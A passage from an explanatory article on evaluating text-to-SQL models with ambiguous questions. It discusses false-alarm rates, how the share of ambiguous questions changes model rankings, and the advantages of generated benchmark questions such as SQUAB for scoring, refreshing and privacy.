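For simplicity, the calculation treats all the other questions as clear, although most of those in ABISS are unanswerable. The lower false-alarm rate comes from Sullutrone and colleagues, who found that models asked for clarification on 3% to 4% of answerable questions when the prompt included a label for the question. Those questions had passed ten rounds of checks, so the rate could well be higher for the messier questions people ask.

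The mix can also change which model is better. Suppose model A flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 20% of clear ones, while model B flags 50% and 4%. A classifies more questions correctly if

0.7r + 0.8(1 − r) > 0.5r + 0.96(1 − r)

which is true when r is above about 44%. A would win on a test where 54% of the questions are ambiguous, and B would win where 16% are. Benchmarks that report the two rates separately let developers redo this calculation for their own users, but a single accuracy figure does not.

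Scores also depend on how often each kind of ambiguity appears. ABISS requests the same number of candidates for each type, so a kind that users rarely produce can count as much as a common one. Emergence AI found that words matching several tables or columns were the most common source of doubt in Spider 2.0-Snow, followed by dates and vague filters. Models tested on ABISS usually recognised vague words but often missed words with several matching columns, so an average over all types could be too high or too low for users whose questions contain a different mix.

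### The case for generated questions

Real questions can be hard to score because logs rarely record what the user meant. When a model's answer differs from the gold query, someone has to work out whether the answer is wrong or based on another reasonable reading. This is easier with generated questions, because the cause of the ambiguity is already recorded. Hazoom and colleagues found that comparing results was unreliable for SEDE, since any condition missing from the text could change the whole answer, so they compared parts of the queries instead.

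Generated questions are also easy to replace when models have seen the old ones in training or when the data has changed. Emergence AI examined 32 answers that did not match the expected results in Spider 2.0-Snow. Changes in live data caused 20 of the mismatches, differences between database programs caused five, and three databases were no longer available. Only four answers had a query mistake. A builder who generates questions from a saved copy of the data can avoid most of these problems and make a new set whenever the schema changes.

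Privacy is perhaps the strongest argument for synthetic questions. Beijing could not share its real questions, so no GPT model has been scored on them, and the synthetic questions are the only evidence in *TACO* of how such models would do. A company can likewise generate tests from its own tables without releasing its employees' questions. But SQUAB sends column names and some data to GPT-4o, so a company with confidential tables would need to replace GPT-4o with a model it can run itself.

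Habibollah and Rafiei also suggest that a system could use SynSQL to check its own SQL for a question that nobody has answered before, because SynSQL generates test data without a gold query.

SQUAB generated questions about Beaver's tables for less than two cents each, so a company could put most of its effort into finding out what its users ask. If it labelled a random sample of 200 real questions and 16% were ambiguous, the true share would probably be between 11% and 21%. With f = 4%, between about 61% and 77% of the model's warnings would then be correct, if its error rates on generated questions also held for real ones.
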